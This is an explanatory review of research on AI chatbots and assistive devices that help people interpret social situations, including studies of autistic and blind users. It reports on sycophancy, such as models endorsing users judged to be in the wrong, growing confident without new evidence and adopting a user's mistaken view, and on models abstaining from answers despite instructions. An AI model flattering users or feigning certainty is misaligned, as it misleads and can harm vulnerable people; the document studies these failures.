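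The researchers accessed the models in March 2025, so the percentages do not describe current products. The wording of the prompt may also have affected the results in either direction. The researchers asked for help to "interpret" a situation, which invites an interpretation, but they also described the situation as ambiguous. The study is good evidence that these routes exist but weak evidence of how often people meet them now.

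### What happens when the user asks again

People rarely ask only one question when a situation worries them. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a test called MentalLoom, which contains 604 short accounts of ambiguous encounters. In one, a friend hands the narrator concert tickets, suggests going together on Saturday, smiles briefly, then goes back to his phone. Language models wrote the accounts, and another model selected them using criteria developed with two psychologists.

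Eight models received each account in three versions: one with no personal background, one that began with symptoms of depression, and one that began with symptoms of social anxiety. In the first message, the user asked for as many plausible explanations as the model could think of. In two follow-ups, the user said they kept going over the event and asked for an explanation in a few sentences. In the final message, the user said they needed "a clear answer" to stop thinking about it. None of the follow-ups added facts about the event.

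Most first answers were tentative. Without a disclosure, about 94% of the explanations were worded as possibilities. This qualifies Yuan and colleagues' result by showing that models can keep several explanations open when the user asks for a list.

By the final message, the share of explanations worded as possibilities had fallen to 61%, and the share worded as likely or preferred had risen from 2% to 34%. Strongly confident explanations stayed at about 5% on average. Most models therefore moved from listing explanations to favoring one, but rarely with strong confidence. DeepSeek-V3.1's share of strongly confident explanations, however, rose from 2% to 18%, and from under 1% to 27% when the user had disclosed social anxiety.

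The share of mere possibilities fell to 54% at the first follow-up, rose to 74% at the next, then fell again. The largest drop came when the request changed from a list to a few sentences, so repetition can't explain the whole change. Fong and colleagues therefore also sent the final request without the earlier dialogue. Replies were more certain after the dialogue than without it, so the earlier messages did have an effect. The comparison does not separate the effect of the user's repeated distress from that of the model's previous answers.

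To measure which way the replies leaned, Fong and colleagues used a certainty-weighted score:

score = average of (direction × certainty)

Direction is +1 if an explanation suggests that the other person thinks well of the user, −1 if it suggests they think badly of the user, and 0 if it suggests neither. Certainty is 1/3 if the explanation is presented as possible, 2/3 if it is presented as likely, and 1 if it is stated confidently.

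Suppose a chatbot gives the analyst three explanations of his supervisor's email: the supervisor might trust him to finish alone (+1/3), might be annoyed with him (−1/3), or might feel overwhelmed (0). The average is 0. When he asks again, the chatbot answers that the supervisor most likely trusts him (+2/3) and repeats the other two explanations. The average is now (2/3 − 1/3 + 0) / 3, or about +11%, although the email hasn't changed. In MentalLoom, the average score rose from +3.8% to +17.7% without a disclosure, and from +5.2% to +23.4% with a disclosure of social anxiety.

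The score measures how far a reply leans in the user's favor, not closure. A flat statement that the supervisor felt overwhelmed would score 0, the same as the balanced list.

Disclosures changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. In the first answers, a disclosure of depression raised the share of negative explanations from 30% to 39%, but explanations favorable to the user also became more common. A model can do both by describing the other person as stressed or unhappy while assuring the user that it isn't personal. That might be kind and might be true, but a user's symptom of depression is not evidence about the other person.

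MentalLoom is more reliable than a set of 24 prompts because it is larger, but its users are scripted, and none of the eight models tested was a leading commercial chatbot. Another limitation is that a language model scored the replies, though it agreed well with the two psychologists on a sample (kappa = 0.82).

### Closure without agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Alignment is often sycophantic, but in reversal the model settles the question by disagreeing with the user. A model can also flatter a user without settling the question, for example by praising how he handled a meeting without deciding what mood his supervisor was in.

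Sycophancy is harder to measure in personal advice than in factual questions because, as *ELEPHANT* (2025) notes, people asking for advice often state no belief for a model to agree with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, instead counted how often replies endorsed what the user had done. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models said the poster was not at fault.

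The same researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. Its replies mentioned the other person less often, which may explain part of the effect. A reply that leaves out a colleague's point of view doesn't help someone who is trying to understand that colleague.

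Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. In one common pattern, which involved both sycophancy and closure, Claude helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

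Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. In a test, models continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic both trained and graded these models, and it says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

Training a model to agree less doesn't necessarily make it more open to other explanations. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained to push back may criticize users who did nothing wrong. Similarly, a model trained to stop confirming a student's fear that a teacher dislikes him might just tell him that he imagined it, without considering what else could explain the teacher's behavior.

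### What fixed-answer tests can show

Recent models do well on many theory-of-mind benchmarks. Liao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on three, and it scored 85%, 74% and 87%. With added software that tracked what each character could see and hear, it reached about 95% on all three. Human scores, available for two of them, were roughly 93%. Without the software, the model correctly answered 98% of one benchmark's questions about beliefs but only 50% of its questions about goals, which are closer to asking what a supervisor meant.

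A single score can hide the difference between identifying what someone believes and predicting what they will do. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It identified what characters knew or believed 99.4% of the time but predicted what they would do next only 28.9% of the time, worse than guessing between the two options. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised this to 63.2%. Larger models may do better, but the gap matters for advice because telling someone how to reply requires predicting how the other person will react.

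Some high scores may also reflect familiarity with the puzzles. In the classic Sally-Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the child being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, note that models have probably seen many similar stories in training. They devised a game in which two copies of a model, each given a profession, try to pick the same word from a list without communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always succeeded when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Players often chose a word linked to their own profession, which their partner could not know.

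*Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) matched the way people use chatbots more closely. The researchers simulated encounters in which one character had a hidden motive, such as undermining a colleague while appearing helpful. Another character then described the events to the chatbot being tested. Because the researchers had assigned the motive, they could check the chatbot's answer against it.

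None of the 12 models tested, including GPT-5.6, Claude 5 Opus and Gemini 3.7 Flash, identified the motive from the first message in more than 81% of cases, while the majority vote of ten people was right in 88%. A panel of ten is a tougher standard than one friend's opinion. The models' answers also shifted when the simulated user leaned toward the wrong motive. Longer conversations did not always help, since they gave a model more chances to ask questions but also more chances to adopt the user's view.

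The models differed greatly in how often they abstained, or declined to give an interpretation. The GPT-5.6 models answered nearly every time. The Claude models abstained in more than a third of cases, despite being instructed to choose, and were right in no more than half. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave an abstention three-quarters of the credit of a correct answer. If a model gets 50 of 100 cases right, abstains in 35 and gets 15 wrong, it scores 50 + (0.75 × 35), or about 76. A model that always answers and gets 76 right scores about the same, but gives 24 wrong interpretations instead of 15.

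In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, as the controller of a simulated household robot. The models were generally good at remembering what residents had told them but worse at working out what a resident believed. Kim and colleagues designed each of the 750 scored episodes to have one appropriate outcome, so the benchmark doesn't test how these models handle a question that has none.

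A model that never committed to an interpretation would do perfectly on Yuan and colleagues' tests of closure, and one that always did could do well on Taubenfeld and colleagues' fixed-answer cases. Users need a model that can tell clear cases from ambiguous ones, and testing for that would require both kinds. *CogToM* (2026), another theory-of-mind benchmark, reports how often two experts agree on the answers to each type of question. Low agreement could help testers find the ambiguous cases.

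### A reply that keeps the question open

A chatbot might answer the analyst's question about "Fine. Send it when it's done" like this (the example is invented):

> It sounds like your supervisor may be a little frustrated with the wait. I'd apologize and promise a firm date.

The word "may" makes this look cautious, but the advice makes sense only if the supervisor is annoyed. If the supervisor was merely busy, the apology brings up a problem that didn't exist. The reply also assumes that a short email is a cold one, which is a convention that not everyone shares. A better reply would be:

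> The email is two short sentences with no greeting and no deadline. Your supervisor could be annoyed, in a hurry, or happy to wait, and the wording alone doesn't show which. If their emails are usually this short, you can't infer much from the length. If they are normally chattier and you have just missed a deadline, annoyance is more likely. You could answer, "Will do. Is Thursday soon enough?" That works in all three cases, and you should be able to tell from the reply whether the timing is a problem.

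This reply follows most of Yuan and colleagues' design suggestions. It separates what the email contains from what it might mean, names the missing evidence, and recommends a step that doesn't depend on one explanation. It is also longer, and some users would find it less satisfying. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, so developers who train on users' ratings may find that replies without a verdict score lower.

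Keeping every explanation open can be a mistake too. If the supervisor had complained the day before about a second missed deadline, a reply that gave all three explanations equal weight would mislead the analyst. The chatbot should tell him that annoyance is the most likely explanation. If he asks again without adding anything new, the chatbot's confidence should not change.

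## Do these aids help autistic people?

Training tools have helped some autistic people with the particular skills they teach, at least over a few weeks. Less is known about whether aids help people interpret everyday interactions. Autistic users often like asking a chatbot what a colleague meant, but most studies record what users think of the answer and don't follow what happens when they act on it.

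The two kinds of aid have different aims, so they need different tests. A training tool is meant to help its user eventually manage without it, so researchers have to test people with the tool switched off, ideally months later and with partners they haven't practiced with. An interpretation aid only has to help while it is being used. The analyst with the curt email may be happy to ask a chatbot again next week, and he cares whether it helps him handle the email better than asking a friend or rereading it himself would.

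The answer also depends on what researchers measure. A device could raise a child's eye-contact score but leave the child more tired, and a study that measured only one of these effects would miss the other.

### Superpower Glass

The Stanford team that adapted Google Glass for autistic children called its software Superpower Glass. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Superpower Glass Improves Socialization in Children with Autism* describes how it worked. When the camera found a face, a green box lit up at the edge of the child's view. The software sorted the expression into one of eight categories, including happy, angry, scared and "meh", and the child saw an emoji and heard a spoken cue. Families could use the glasses in free play or in one of two games. In "capture the smile", the child tried to bring out an emotion in a relative, for example by telling a joke. In "guess the emotion", a relative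 acted out emotions for the child to name.

Catalin Voss, Dennis Wall and colleagues tested the glasses in a randomized trial published in 2019. It included 71 children aged 6 to 12, 63 of them boys. All the children were already receiving applied behavior analysis, a therapy that teaches skills in small steps and rewards desired behavior. Forty children added the glasses, and the other 31 continued with therapy alone. The researchers asked families in the glasses group to complete four 20-minute sessions a week for six weeks, three with relatives and one with the therapist.

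By the end, the children with glasses had gained 4.58 points more than the others on the socialization part of the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, which describe how a child copes with daily life. This score has a standard deviation of 15 in the general population, so the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers reported 1.62 as the standard deviation of the effect, but that number fits their p-value of 0.005 only if it is a standard error, the uncertainty in the average. If so, the true average difference is plausibly between about 1.4 and 7.8 points.

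The trial had three other main measures: a parent questionnaire on social behavior, a standard test of recognizing emotions, and the team's own "Emotion Guessing Game," in which an examiner acted out 40 emotions for the child to name. Results on all three improved, but none of the improvements was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing four measures. The last two directly test whether a child can recognize emotions, the skill the emoji were supposed to teach. The trial is therefore better evidence that parents thought their children had become more sociable than that the children learned to read faces.

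The parents' opinion is itself a problem because the Vineland relies on what a caregiver reports, and parents know whether their child is wearing computerized glasses. In a news report on the trial, Metz quotes this objection from Catherine Lord, a clinical psychologist at UCLA who specializes in autism. The staff who assessed the children didn't know who had the glasses, but that can't stop parents' hopes from affecting their answers.

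It is also unclear how much the software contributed. The control group had no substitute activity, so the children with glasses got extra hours of face games with their families as well as a device. In the most popular game, "Guess the emotion", played in about 40% of sessions, the relative controlled the feedback by hand, so a parent could have run something similar with picture cards.

Stanford began a second trial to find out which part of the program worked. The trial compared a version that encouraged looking at faces with one that taught emotion recognition, according to Stanford University's *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass*. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped it in 2020 after 20 children had enrolled. Even a completed trial would not have shown whether the glasses themselves help, because both groups wore them.

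Children in the 2019 trial wore the glasses on about half as many days as the researchers had asked, and Wall suggested that more use would bring larger gains. But an earlier pilot, *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, found no significant correlation between days of use and improvement. That result is weak evidence either way, because five of the 24 children withdrew and the researchers excluded five more for low use, leaving 14. The 2019 trial handled this better by analyzing children in their assigned groups, however little they used the glasses. Its registry record, which Syfrah (2018) reproduces, lists an enrollment of 74, three more than the published total.

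It is unclear whether the gains carried over to life without the glasses. One strength of the trial is that the Vineland measures ordinary behavior, but the children were still using the glasses during the six weeks it covered. The control group received them immediately afterwards, which ended the comparison. HealthExec's *AI-driven wearable acts as social guide for children with autism* reports that scores on two measures rose further at a later test. Without a control group, the researchers couldn't tell whether the children had improved or had become used to the tests.

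The researchers chose all the measures and registered them in June 2018, two months after the last child's final visit. The registry lists three primary outcomes, while the published report has four. This discrepancy doesn't overturn the Vineland result, which would pass the stricter threshold in either case. But registering the measures before the trial would have ruled out choosing them after seeing the data.

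One father told Metz that he couldn't judge whether the glasses had helped his son recognize emotions, but he saw a marked improvement in eye contact. Twelve of the 14 families in the pilot noticed the same improvement. Parents may welcome this, but eye contact is uncomfortable for many autistic people, and a child who learns to make more of it may be learning to mask. One eight-year-old in the trial found the glasses "kind of boring", but neither study's main measures recorded what the children wanted from them.

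Stanford then licensed Superpower Glass exclusively to Cognoa, a company that Wall had founded, according to Muoio's *Stanford Medicine licenses Google Glass-based autism tech to Cognoa*. IEEE Spectrum's *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids "See" Emotions*, the developers' own account, adds that the US Food and Drug Administration gave it a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not approval. But Google stopped selling the last version of Glass in March 2023 and ended support that September, according to its *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023). Devices that people already owned kept working, without updates. Wall Lab's *Autism Therapy on Glass*, the project's page at Stanford, cites the 2019 trial as its clinical result and lists no later trial and no product for sale.

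### A chatbot for practicing empathetic replies

Noora, another Stanford project, has better evidence of carry-over because its developers tested people in conversation without it. Lynn Kern Koegel, Monica Lam and colleagues designed it to teach users how to respond when someone shares a feeling. It doesn't interpret other people during real encounters. *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies of it.

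In a session, Noora presents a statement, such as a complaint about a stressful job. The user decides whether it is positive, negative or neutral, then types or speaks a reply. Noora shows confetti on the screen after a supportive reply and suggests a better answer after an off-topic or cold one. The developers wrote the scenarios in advance to keep the language model from generating unsuitable ones.

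The first study was a randomized trial with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. All of them could hold a 20-minute conversation and had shown some difficulty with empathetic replies. Half practiced for about four weeks, aiming for ten exchanges a day on five days a week, while the other half waited. Before and after, each participant talked for 20 minutes with a human partner, and independent raters scored the recording. The share of appropriate empathetic responses rose from about 17% to 51% in the group that practiced and hardly changed in the group that waited.

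That is a large gain in unaided conversation, but the raters were looking for much the same kind of reply that Noora had taught. A participant could learn to answer a complaint with "That sounds hard" without getting any better at noticing how people feel. This habit may still be useful, and plenty of non-autistic people rely on it. Participants gave the expected reply more often, but the score doesn't measure whether their partners felt understood or whether the participants made more friends.

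The comparison with a waiting list also can't show whether Noora works as well as a human teacher, or whether four weeks of any conversation practice would have helped as much. The final conversation took place straight after the training, so the result gives little evidence about whether people keep the skill.

The second study tested Noora with three autistic interns at a hospital, aged 19 to 22, who used it before or after their shifts three days a week. They started at different times, in what is called a multiple baseline design. If each person improves only after their own start date, a workplace change that affected everyone is a less likely explanation. Job coaches made unannounced remarks, such as mentioning a mistake at work, and noted how the interns responded. One intern's share of empathetic replies rose from about half to between 75% and 100%. Another's rose from about 29% to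 a consistently high level. The third intern improved clearly only after the researchers let him use voice-to-text, and he eventually reached 90%.

These tests were closer to ordinary life than a recorded conversation in a study. But the coaches both made the remarks and recorded the replies, and they probably knew who had started training, which could have made their scoring more generous. A study of three people can show that the training can work in a workplace, but not how often it would. The third intern's experience suggests that typing may have been part of his difficulty. If so, a low early score reflected the software as well as his conversation.

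Koegel's team chose verbal empathy as the outcome, judged by mostly non-autistic conventions. According to Dolan, the program was meant for people who had asked for help with social expectations, and both autistic and non-autistic people tested its statements and sample replies. That answers much of the objection about masking for an adult who wants to get through small talk at work. It is less convincing for an 11-year-old, whose parents may have been the ones who asked for help. In a survey afterwards, 67% of participants in the randomized trial said they had enjoyed using Noora.

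Other software for autistic children has also produced clearer gains in the skills it teaches than in broader measures. *Effectiveness of Digital Health Technologies in the Management of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which children using a language program mastered about 50 more of its targets than children still waiting to use it, and kept the gain a month later. Another program, used on a tablet, improved some visual and motor skills but made no significant difference to its trial's main measure. Two more trials also found no significant difference on their main measures. These programs did not read emotions, so their results are only a rough guide to how a social perception aid would perform.

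### Making an expression easier to see

Researchers at Kingston University tried altering pictures of faces to make the emotion easier to recognize, instead of training the viewer. In *Assistive facial expression recognition for children with autism using re-enactment* (2025), they combined an expression classifier with re-enactment software, which can redraw a face with a different or stronger expression. They tested the pictures on 48 participants, some of them autistic. Expressions were easier to recognize in the enhanced versions, both for the group as a whole and for the autistic participants.

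This result is useful, but it concerns performance with the aid present. The study did not establish whether practice with clearer faces helps anyone read ordinary ones, or whether the benefit extends from pictures to a moving face in conversation. The researchers also chose the outcome, which was matching an expression to its label. Because facial expressions are only weakly linked to feelings, a better score doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of what someone feels.

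A live version could also strengthen the wrong expression. The Kingston classifier matched about 68% of reference labels with seven categories and 65% with eight, so it would sometimes make this mistake if it decided which expression to strengthen. A slightly puzzled colleague might then look clearly angry, and the user would no longer see the ambiguous expression that could have prompted a question.

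### GPT-4 against a disguised human adviser

Researchers began to study everyday interpretation in this way when people started asking chatbots about problems at work. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) asked 11 autistic workers to discuss their difficulties at work with two advisers, Paprika and Pepper. Paprika was a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Pepper was a graduate student with three years of work experience, who had taken advice from a specialist on supporting a neurodivergent colleague. The researchers told participants that both advisers were automated, so that nobody would soften their criticism to spare a person's feelings, and explained the deception afterwards.

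Each participant had two conversations of up to ten minutes with each adviser and rated each conversation from 1 to 7. The researchers alternated the order. After six participants, they noticed that GPT-4 was replying faster and at greater length than the human, so for the last five they slowed it down and kept its answers about as long as the human's.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | GPT-4, all 11 | Human, all 11 | GPT-4, last 5 | Human, last 5 |
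|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.75 | 4.20 | 5.67 | 3.44 |
| Understanding of the user | 6.05 | 4.75 | 6.11 | 4.22 |
| Willingness to use again | 6.00 | 4.35 | 6.44 | 4.33 |
| Dependability | 5.55 | 4.40 | 5.56 | 3.56 |

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4, and nine wanted to keep using it. The gap in ratings did not shrink when the researchers matched speed and length, so neither can explain the preference.

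Nine participants also liked the layout of the answers, which often came as numbered steps or lists. Six valued privacy, and some liked the polite tone or not being judged for wandering off the subject. Few of these reasons concern the quality of the social advice. In Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues*, Andrew Begel, who led the research team, also attributes the preference to how the chatbot gave its advice.

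The human adviser often asked for more information before answering, while GPT-4 assumed the missing context and answered at once. Seven participants found the extra questions off-putting. Four were uneasy about GPT-4's assumptions, which made them less sure that the advice applied to them. The dislike of extra questions makes interpretive closure harder to fix. A chatbot that asked the analyst whether his supervisor's emails are usually short would give him a better answer, but he might stop using it.

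Participants may have cared most about how the chatbot compared with the help they already had. Five said they had nobody to rely on for advice about communication at work. One described her husband's reactions as "pretty hurtful" and no longer asked him. Others had approached human resources departments and been ignored or refused. Seven said they would make the chatbot their main source of help. One of them, the woman whose remark gave the paper its title, explained that not every company is inclusive. The two who hesitated wanted to be sure their own voice came through in a conflict.

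### What the job coach objected to

After the sessions, a counselor who runs a job-training program for autistic students spent two and a half hours reviewing the conversations. She found much of GPT-4's general advice similar to her own. When GPT-4 told a participant to keep written records of a dispute with a supervisor, she called the answer "great, actually, perfect". She also saw strong demand for help as soon as a problem comes up, which a coach can rarely provide.

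The counselor said the advice often assumed a non-autistic user and a cooperative workplace. GPT-4 told one participant to start by being approachable, without explaining how. It encouraged another to embrace their unique qualities, which some autistic people have found gets them into trouble at work. It advised a veterinarian's assistant facing a confrontation to put the patient's well-being and satisfaction first, which the counselor thought could push her to overextend herself for her employer's benefit.

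GPT-4's advice also tended to assume that things would go well. It could prepare someone to ask a supervisor for accommodations but not for the supervisor's refusal. A user who finds it hard to improvise in conversation would need more help preparing for the refusal than for the request.

Two participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic, which helped only a little. The researchers saw less advice that called for masking, but they still saw some. In one case, GPT-4 then suggested telling people at work about the diagnosis, which can expose an employee to discrimination.

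The counselor rated the human adviser's answers satisfactory without reservations, although most participants had liked them less. The study can't show who was right, because nobody followed the advice and reported back. A participant knows her workplace and what she can bear to do there, while the counselor has seen how similar plans turn out. Whose judgment should count more depends partly on values.

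Eleven people are enough to show that some autistic workers prefer a chatbot to a human adviser, and to reveal reasons that a survey might have missed, but too few to show how common the preference is. Even in a random sample, a count of nine out of 11 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 48% to 98%. The participants were in fact volunteers who had answered notices mentioning chatbots. Nine were women, and nine had a degree. None was nonspeaking, and the researchers thought few, if any, had an intellectual disability.

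Small samples are even worse at detecting uncommon harm. Suppose one user in 20 would lose a job or a friendship by acting on a chatbot's advice. There is a 57% chance (0.95^11) that a group of 11 would include no such person, so a study of that size could easily miss the harm even if researchers followed everyone for long enough to see it. The counselor's review avoids part of this problem, since a single bad answer shows that a failure is possible. But one reviewer can't show how often it occurs or whether other coaches would agree.

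The advice is dated, since it came from GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021. The researchers had also told it to keep its answers to about two paragraphs, which left little room for a backup plan. Current models may do better on the points the counselor complained about. Several of the reasons for liking a chatbot, such as privacy, low cost and availability at any hour, don't depend on the model and probably still apply.

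### Everyday use outside the study session

In *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik and colleagues (2025) analyzed discussions from 61 neurodivergent communities on Reddit. Posters used language models for communication, emotional support and learning, as well as work. Some complained that the answers were too neurotypical and shared reworded prompts to get around this. Because these people had chosen the tools themselves, their complaint suggests that the counselor who made the same criticism was not merely imposing a professional's standards.

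*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) examined autistic users' accounts of ChatGPT and found that they used it both to work out what non-autistic people meant and to rewrite their own messages for non-autistic readers. Some posts also described dependence on it. In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"* (Glazko, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a few neurodivergent heavy users documented their own use of generative AI through diaries and interviews. The study found that generative AI could help them regain control in settings that had reduced it, but could also leave them torn between expressing themselves and conforming.

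Posts and diaries like these show what people do when no researcher has set the task, but not how often an interpretation was right or whether it helped the user. People who gave up on chatbots after a bad answer are less likely to write about them, and skilled early adopters may get better results than newcomers would.

A purpose-built tool can offer help within the conversation. *TwIPS* (2024) presents a texting application that uses a language model to explain the tone and meaning of an incoming message, check how the user's own message may come across, and suggest other wording. Eight autistic participants tried it in a laboratory, using simulated conversations. They found it a convenient way to get clarification and preferred it to tone indicators, which are short tags added to messages, such as "/s" for sarcasm. They also used it to reflect on their own writing.

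*NeuroBridge* (2025) objects that most such tools ask autistic people to adapt to everyone else. Its system instead teaches non-autistic people how autistic people express themselves and how their own behavior affects the conversation. This approach follows from the double empathy problem, and it would spare autistic people some of the work of translating. However, it can help the analyst tonight only if his supervisor has already used it.

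Whichever side receives the help, these studies of everyday use rely on users' opinions and accounts, so they don't measure whether people understood each other better. A trial of a texting aid could measure this by asking senders what they meant by each message and comparing their answers with what recipients understood with and without the aid.

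## What do blind people gain from automated descriptions of other people?

Blind people gain most clearly from simple cues, such as who is in the room, where they are and whether they are paying attention. In a 2024 virtual reality test, such cues helped blind and low-vision people judge who was listening to them. There is much less evidence that reports of facial expressions improve a conversation. Every cue also takes some of the user's attention away from the conversation, and some blind people would rather not have them.

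### What users want to know

*A Multimodal Assistive System for Helping Visually Impaired in Social Interactions* (Sarfraz, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier survey of 27 people with visual impairments, whose highest-rated needs included knowing the names, number and positions of the people around them, which way each person was facing, and when someone looked at them. Sighted people often choose the next speaker with a glance, so a blind person who misses that cue may answer a question meant for someone else, or stay silent while everyone waits.

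Users may want more than names. In *SocialCue* (Bossio Botero, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), two blind or low-vision people discussed a set of still images with the researchers and wanted to know a person's identity, facial expression and physical description, and whether the person was free to talk. A description of someone's hair, clothes or glasses lets a user recognize a stranger who comes back later.

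Some of these requests are easier to meet than others. A user can check a name by greeting the person, but judging whether someone is free to talk requires interpretation, since a man standing alone at a party may be hoping for company, waiting for a friend or avoiding the host.

Some needs come from a particular job. In *Accessible Nonverbal Cues to Support Conversations in VR*, Jung, Collins and colleagues (2024) interviewed a blind special education teacher. Some of his students point at what they want instead of speaking, and he has to ask a classroom aide what a student is looking at. Other participants wanted to know when someone was checking a phone, raising a hand or reaching out for a handshake. One said that sighted people sometimes forget she can't see and answer her by shaking their heads.

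### Speech, sound and vibration

A spoken cue can give a blind user a name or a detailed description, but it competes with the conversation the user is already listening to. Spatial sound can also indicate where a person is by making their name seem to come from that direction. Vibration leaves the ears free, but users can reliably tell only a few patterns apart.

The early prototypes relied on speech, and their users soon asked for less of it. *Expression* (Anam, Alam and Yeasin, 2014) described an aid that ran on Google Glass. The camera sent pictures of the other person's face to a server that checked for smiles, yawns, sleepiness and head movements, and the wearer heard a label such as "Smile" or "Looking Right". The first version labeled the face continuously. After three visually impaired advisers objected, the developers made it speak only when the expression changed or lasted unusually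 long.

Anam and colleagues tested Expression with six visually impaired people and four blindfolded sighted students, in conversations of about ten minutes. The software caught 81 of 95 expressions and head movements, but it also announced 30 that hadn't happened, so about 27% of its announcements were wrong. They report an F1 score of 0.773, but they seem to have swapped precision and recall in their table of results.

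The visually impaired participants still rated Expression at about 4.4 out of 5, though half of them had helped to design it, which may have made their ratings more generous. One participant liked Glass because it drew less attention than her white cane, which made people scatter to make room for her.

Sarfraz and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, added directional sound and vibration. Their user wore a wide-angle camera on the chest, earphones that left the ears open, and a belt with 16 small motors. When the user pressed a key, the system spoke the number and names of the people in view. When someone turned toward the user, it played the words "eye contact", sped up until they were barely recognizable as speech, followed by the person's name. The sound came from that person's direction, and the belt could also vibrate on that side. If more than two people were looking,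 the user heard only how many.

Twelve visually impaired people tried the system in group discussions with three to five sighted people. For realism, the sighted people directed questions by looking at someone instead of saying a name. Each user took part without the system, with sound alone, and with sound and the belt, in random order.

Users found the discussion more work with the system. Their average scores on a workload questionnaire rose from 3.94 without it to 5.58 with sound and 7.31 with sound and the belt. Yet all 12 users said they would rather attend a meeting with the system than without it, and eight preferred the version with the belt. They may have thought the information was worth the effort, but they were also giving their opinion to the people who built the system. Sarfraz and colleagues did not report whether users answered more of the questions meant for them, which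 would have been a better test of the benefit.

A correct cue can still get in the way. While someone was asking one user a question, the system announced that the speaker was looking at the user. The announcement "made me miss one word in the question", the user said, and left them unsure whether to answer. Other users wanted the system to stay quiet while they were speaking, or to speak only during pauses. In separate tests, the system's error rates were about 11% for names and 13% for head direction. A wrong name could embarrass a user who greeted a colleague with it.

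These descriptions only work if the camera captures a face, and a blind wearer can't see what the camera is pointing at. In *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera*, Lee, Sato and colleagues (2021) tested smart glasses with 10 blind people, who approached sighted people in a corridor to ask for information. The glasses took one picture a second and spoke messages such as "a person is near on the left, not looking at you", leaving out anything that hadn't changed.

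The software detected people by their faces, but the wearers' head movements sometimes left the face out of the image, especially at close range, when the wearer was about to speak to the person and needed the cue most. Some wearers learned to combine several readings instead of trusting one, though they still had no sure way to check some of those readings.

### PeopleLens

Microsoft's *PeopleLens* describes a head-worn research device for blind children. When the child turns toward someone the device recognizes, it speaks that person's name so that it seems to come from them. The child can use the names to build a mental map of who is nearby. A light on the device also shows other children when the wearer has noticed them, which partly replaces the eye contact that sighted children use.

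PeopleLens leaves the interpretation to the child. A girl who hears a classmate's name on her left can call out to him, and she will learn more about whether he wants to play from his reply than from a guess based on his face. The Decoder's *Microsoft's PeopleLens is like a sound visor for blind people* reported that Microsoft and the University of Bristol were recruiting blind children aged 5 to 11 for a three-month study starting in September 2022. Children in the project played games with their peers to practice directing their attention to other people.

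*The Ambivalent Experience of Eye Contact for People with Visual Impairments* (Wieland, Koch and Sedlmair, 2026) discusses a long-term case study of blind and sighted children using the PeopleLens device at school. The device worked better in simple situations than in complex ones, where scanning the room with it became an extra task and the wearer succeeded less often in getting another child to share her attention. She also could not tell from PeopleLens whether the other child had noticed her attempt. A sighted child would usually see at once that an attempt had failed and try again.

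### Detecting attention in virtual reality

Jung and colleagues have the clearest evidence that cues can improve a blind person's understanding of a conversation, because they tested whether participants' judgments were right. They first worked with six blind and low-vision people to design cues for five behaviors. The six preferred short sounds and found familiar effects, like those on television game shows, easier to link with an emotion than musical patterns. Five cues at once overwhelmed them, so the researchers kept three.

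| Behavior | Cue | Kept for the main test? |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | Continuous buzz in the hand controllers | Yes |
| Nod | Two high xylophone notes, played twice in 1 second | Yes |
| Head shake | Two low flute notes, played twice in under 1 second | Yes |
| Smile | Cheerful chimes for 2 seconds | No |
| Frown | Low trumpet sound for 1 second | No |

In the main test, 16 blind and low-vision people debated light topics, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, with two researchers in a virtual meeting room. In each half of a debate, the researchers followed a secret plan in which both, one or neither of them paid attention. The participant then said whether each researcher had been listening. Each participant had the cues in one debate and not in another.

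Participants were right in 56 of 64 judgments (87.5%) with the cues and 44 of 64 (68.8%) without them. Guessing would have given about 32. Eleven people did better with the cues, four did the same and one did worse. Participants had evidently learned quite a lot from voices alone, but the cues cut their errors from 20 to 8.

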